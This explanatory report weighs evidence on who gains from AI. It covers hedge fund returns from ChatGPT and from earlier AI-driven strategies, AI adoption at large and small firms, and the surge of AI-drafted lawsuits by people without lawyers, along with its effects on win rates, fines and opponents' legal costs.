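Sheng and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their May 2025 draft that smaller, younger and less active hedge funds gained no significant returns from AI. They left this out of the August draft's abstract but kept it in the text. The table converts the August draft's quarterly estimates into yearly gains from the same increase in reliance, before adjusting for risk.

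| Hedge funds ranked by | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth | p-value of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 1.1% | 4.6% | 0.079 |
| Age | 0.7% | 7.3% | below 0.001 |
| Trading activity | 1.0% | 3.9% | 0.092 |

The finding held up after that revision, but it is much stronger for age than for size. The p-values are one-tailed, so they count only gaps in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.16 for size, which most researchers would not call significant. The smallest funds' true result could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.4 percent a year to a gain of 4.7 percent, and the top of that range is as high as the largest funds' estimated gain.

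Only managers with at least $100 million in reportable shares have to file, so even the smallest of these funds are large. The comparison is therefore little evidence of whether a household with $50,000 could profit from asking ChatGPT about stocks.

### AI-driven funds that lost their lead

Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, studied a much smaller and older group. They counted a hedge fund as AI-driven only if its own strategy description mentioned using AI techniques to make predictions and generate trading signals. Most of these funds used machine learning long before ChatGPT.

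*Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that before 2017, AI-driven funds outperformed other hedge funds by about 0.5 percentage points a month, or roughly 6 percent a year. In later years the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Funds that had adopted AI early also lost their advantage.

| | Sheng and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
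| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as using AI | ChatGPT's reading of company calls helps to explain the fund's trades | The fund describes its strategy as using AI to predict and trade |
| Share of hedge funds | Almost 60% in 2024 | 2.7% in 2023 |
| Period | 2016 to 2024, with about two years after ChatGPT | 2005 to 2024 |
| Main use | Choosing individual companies' shares | Broad bets across markets that are easy to trade in |
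| Advantage | 2 to 4% a year from mid-2022 | About 6% a year before 2017, none detectable since |

The two results are compatible. A fund whose analysts use ChatGPT to summarise conference calls would count in Sheng and colleagues' study but not in Chen and colleagues'. Sheng and colleagues found an advantage in the first two years of a new tool, while Chen and colleagues found that an earlier advantage lasted for years and then faded. Two years of data are too few to show whether the ChatGPT advantage will also last for years and then fade.

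The information advantage that hedge funds gained by adopting AI early may already be shrinking. Dealers who quote prices for a stock widen the gap between their buying and selling prices when they fear that some traders know more than they do. In 2022, this gap was wider for stocks in which funds that relied heavily on AI held larger stakes, and the effect was about seven times as large on days when companies announced earnings. By 2024, when most hedge funds had adopted AI, the effect on announcement days had disappeared, which Sheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that other funds had caught up with the early users.

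### Why the older advantage faded

According to the abstract of *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen et al., 2025), the advantage "mostly disappeared with the growth of AI-driven investing". The natural explanation is competition, since mispricings shrink as more funds look for them.

However, AI-driven funds still held only about $12 billion in 2024, and they don't seem to have crowded into the same trades. The average correlation between their returns was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other hedge funds. The 2025 abstract had reported the opposite. University of Melbourne's *AI-driven investing* concludes from the newer results that copying one strategy does not explain the lost advantage. Competition could still explain it if the competitors were mostly funds using similar statistical methods without calling them AI, but the timing alone does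 not prove this.

Chen and colleagues also compared AI-driven funds with other funds run by the same adviser. The AI funds earned about 0.35 percentage points more a month, which suggests that the advantage came from the strategies rather than from better advisers adopting AI first.

The speed of the decline matters a great deal for step 3, compounding. Suppose a fund's advantage starts at 0.5 percentage points a month and shrinks by 0.06 points every year, about the rate that Chen and colleagues found. The advantage disappears in the ninth year and leaves the fund about a third larger than an equally good rival without AI. If the advantage had lasted thirty years at full strength, the fund would have ended up six times as large as the rival. A temporary lead can therefore create a lasting gap in wealth, but a fairly modest one unless the leader can use its profits to buy the next lead, which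 the early AI funds apparently did not manage to do.

Those funds were buying and building tools that rivals could eventually buy or build too. A developer that traded with a model it never released might keep its lead for longer, but neither study covers that case.

### Adoption and profits at large and small firms

Large companies are adopting AI agents quickly. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling them, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among American firms of all sizes, use of AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to Census Bureau data that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis cited in August 2026. Most firms are small, so the Census figure mainly describes small firms.

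Both figures are self-reported by firms, and the questions differ. A firm might say it uses AI because one employee drafts emails with a chatbot, whereas "scaling" agents means extending them across a business. This suggests that the real gap between large and small firms is wider than 18 percentage points. But McKinsey's respondents are not a random sample of companies, and McKinsey sells advice about AI.

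AI adoption has widened, but the share of companies telling McKinsey that it had any effect on their operating profit has stayed at 37 percent. That figure depends on executives' own judgement of what changed their profits, and it counts a gain of 0.1 percent the same as one of 20 percent. It also doesn't show whether large companies gained more than small ones.

Profits could stay flat even if AI works well, because competition can force firms to pass the savings on to customers, as Atkinson expects. A firm might truthfully report no effect on profit even though it would have lost customers without AI.

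In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) used employees' résumés, rather than executives' opinions, to measure how many AI specialists American firms employed. In the decade before ChatGPT, firms that invested more in AI grew faster in sales and employment, largely because they developed more products. Those firms had to hire scarce specialists, whereas a small property company can now rent a capable agent for a few dollars an hour, so the pattern may not continue.

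### More lawsuits without lawyers

American courts offer rare evidence of how people with little money use AI. Nan Zhong's difficulty finding a lawyer is an extreme case of a problem that chatbots might solve. Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations about suits alleging discrimination against Asian American applicants. Some did not want to fight institutions with far more legal resources. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that he and his son then used AI to draft and file the complaints in early 2025, and have had some early success.

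Shah and Levy (2026), in *Pro Se Automation*, examined about 4.6 million federal civil cases, leaving out those brought by prisoners. People who represented themselves ("pro se" litigants) filed an average of about 23,000 suits a year from 2005 to 2022, then 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. Their share of all such cases rose from about 11 percent to 16.8 percent.

Several details suggest that AI caused much of the rise. Filings grew most in simpler kinds of case, such as consumer credit and employment discrimination, and much less in complex ones such as patent suits. Shah and Levy also ran 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through software that detects AI-written text. Thubron reports in *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* that the software flagged more than 18 percent of the 2026 complaints. With only 200 complaints a year,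 the true figure could easily be 5 points higher or lower, and the software would miss people who used AI for research but wrote the complaint themselves.

The same thing seems to be happening in housing cases and in state courts. Among people without a lawyer, federal suits under the Fair Housing Act rose 69 percent and employment suits rose 49 percent, according to a law firm's count cited in Strom's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (2026). KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford University researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection cases, in two California counties.

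### Whether more filings have meant more wins

Levy told Law360 Pulse that it is still extremely rare for a pro se litigant to win, and he and Shah found that outcomes were largely unchanged. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied about 2.8 million federal filings and also found no evidence of better win rates. Complaints that showed signs of AI drafting were more likely to be dismissed, and their cases tended to end at an earlier stage.

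The number of wins can rise even when the win rate does not. If pro se litigants won 2 percent of their cases, 23,000 suits would produce 460 wins and 41,490 would produce about 830. Hundreds more people would get something from a court each year, but a study of the win rate alone would show no change.

AI could even be improving people's chances of winning without raising the overall win rate. For example, if 100 people used to sue without a lawyer each year and 5 won, AI might raise the number of winners among those 100 to 8 but also encourage another 80 people with weaker claims to sue, of whom only 1 wins. The overall rate would still be 5 percent (9 of 180). Neither study's data can distinguish this case from one in which AI helps nobody.

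The higher dismissal rate for AI-drafted complaints has a similar problem. AI detection works best on unedited text. A careful litigant who checks the chatbot's legal claims and rewrites its draft may be counted as someone who never used AI, so the comparison may partly be between careless litigants and everyone else.

Donald Sauve used AI to pursue a lawsuit that no adviser could have won, because the court had no power to hear it. The Minnesota man first sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge for $275,000 with a handwritten complaint, which the court dismissed for lack of jurisdiction. Three months later he returned with a typed complaint and 50 further filings, prepared with help from ChatGPT and Claude. The court dismissed that case too, Thubron reports, and the judge ordered that anything else he sent be shredded.

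These data cover plaintiffs in federal courts, but a tenant facing eviction is usually a defendant in a state or local court. She doesn't have to come up with a legal claim, and could gain a lot just by responding to the lawsuit on time. Chatbots may therefore help her more than they help the average pro se plaintiff, but federal filing statistics would not show it.

### Invented citations and larger legal bills

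AI systems sometimes invent court decisions, and judges have fined people who cited them. A federal judge in Illinois fined one plaintiff $1,500 in March 2026. TechRound's *AI gave everyone a lawyer now the courts are drowning* counts at least 24 pro se litigants (people representing themselves) who have had to pay penalties for their use of AI since the second half of 2023. Pro se litigants filed more than 100,000 federal suits between 2023 and 2025, so fines are rare even if the true number is ten times as high, though a $1,500 fine would be a serious blow to a tenant who is behind on her rent.

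A more common burden falls on opponents and courts, who must read every filing. By 2025, pro se (self-represented) cases were generating 158 percent more docket entries in their first 180 days than before AI. The number of cases had risen by only about 80 percent, so the average case must have generated more entries too. Lawyers told Futurism (*MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"*) that AI-generated motions had raised some clients' bills from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands. Courts often order the filer to pay, but a filer with no money may be unable to.

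Chatbots give people without lawyers a new kind of leverage. If a chatbot writes a motion for a few cents and the other side's lawyer spends five hours answering it at $300 an hour, the motion costs the opponent $1,500. A landlord might pay a tenant $2,000 to settle even a weak claim, and a count of courtroom wins would not include that payment. The pressure to settle would be greatest for someone who rents out a single apartment. A company with several thousand apartments and salaried lawyers could afford to fight, and could use AI to draft its replies.

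Large law firms have adopted AI faster than small ones. In the American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey, 46 percent of lawyers at firms with at least 100 lawyers said they used AI tools, compared with 18 percent of solo practitioners. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports that docket entries in cases with lawyers have also risen, by 23 percent per case. Lawyers might be using AI to write more, or they might be answering more filings. Neither Cohen-Sasson nor Shah and Levy measured whether lawyers' use of AI changed their clients' results, so the court data provide much more evidence about the weaker side's tools than the stronger side's.

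### How adopters differ from everyone else

These funds, firms and litigants chose whether to use AI, and those that did differ from the rest in ways that also affect results. Sheng and colleagues found in their May draft that the hedge funds that adopted ChatGPT first were already larger, more active and more successful. A difference-in-differences comparison removes the advantages those funds had all along, but not any that appeared around the same time as ChatGPT. For example, managers who were enthusiastic about technology may have tried ChatGPT early and also bought chipmakers' shares before the AI boom. Their funds would have done well even if ChatGPT had been no help, and standard adjustments for risk would remove only part of this effect.

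ChatGPT's outages offer a partial check on whether the tool itself produced the gains, because they interrupt access for well-run and badly run funds alike. Sheng and colleagues found that the apparent benefit of AI was smaller in quarters with many outages, but only on two of their four measures of returns. About 80 percent of the managers they surveyed had noticed no effect from outages, so this is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused the gains.

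The fund studies may make AI look more useful than it is, but the court studies probably have the opposite bias. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings take the most promising cases, which leaves weaker ones to people who then turn to a chatbot.

A court could answer the question for its own cases by offering an AI assistant to every second tenant who arrives without a lawyer, much as Philadelphia assigned every fifth murder defendant to its public defenders.
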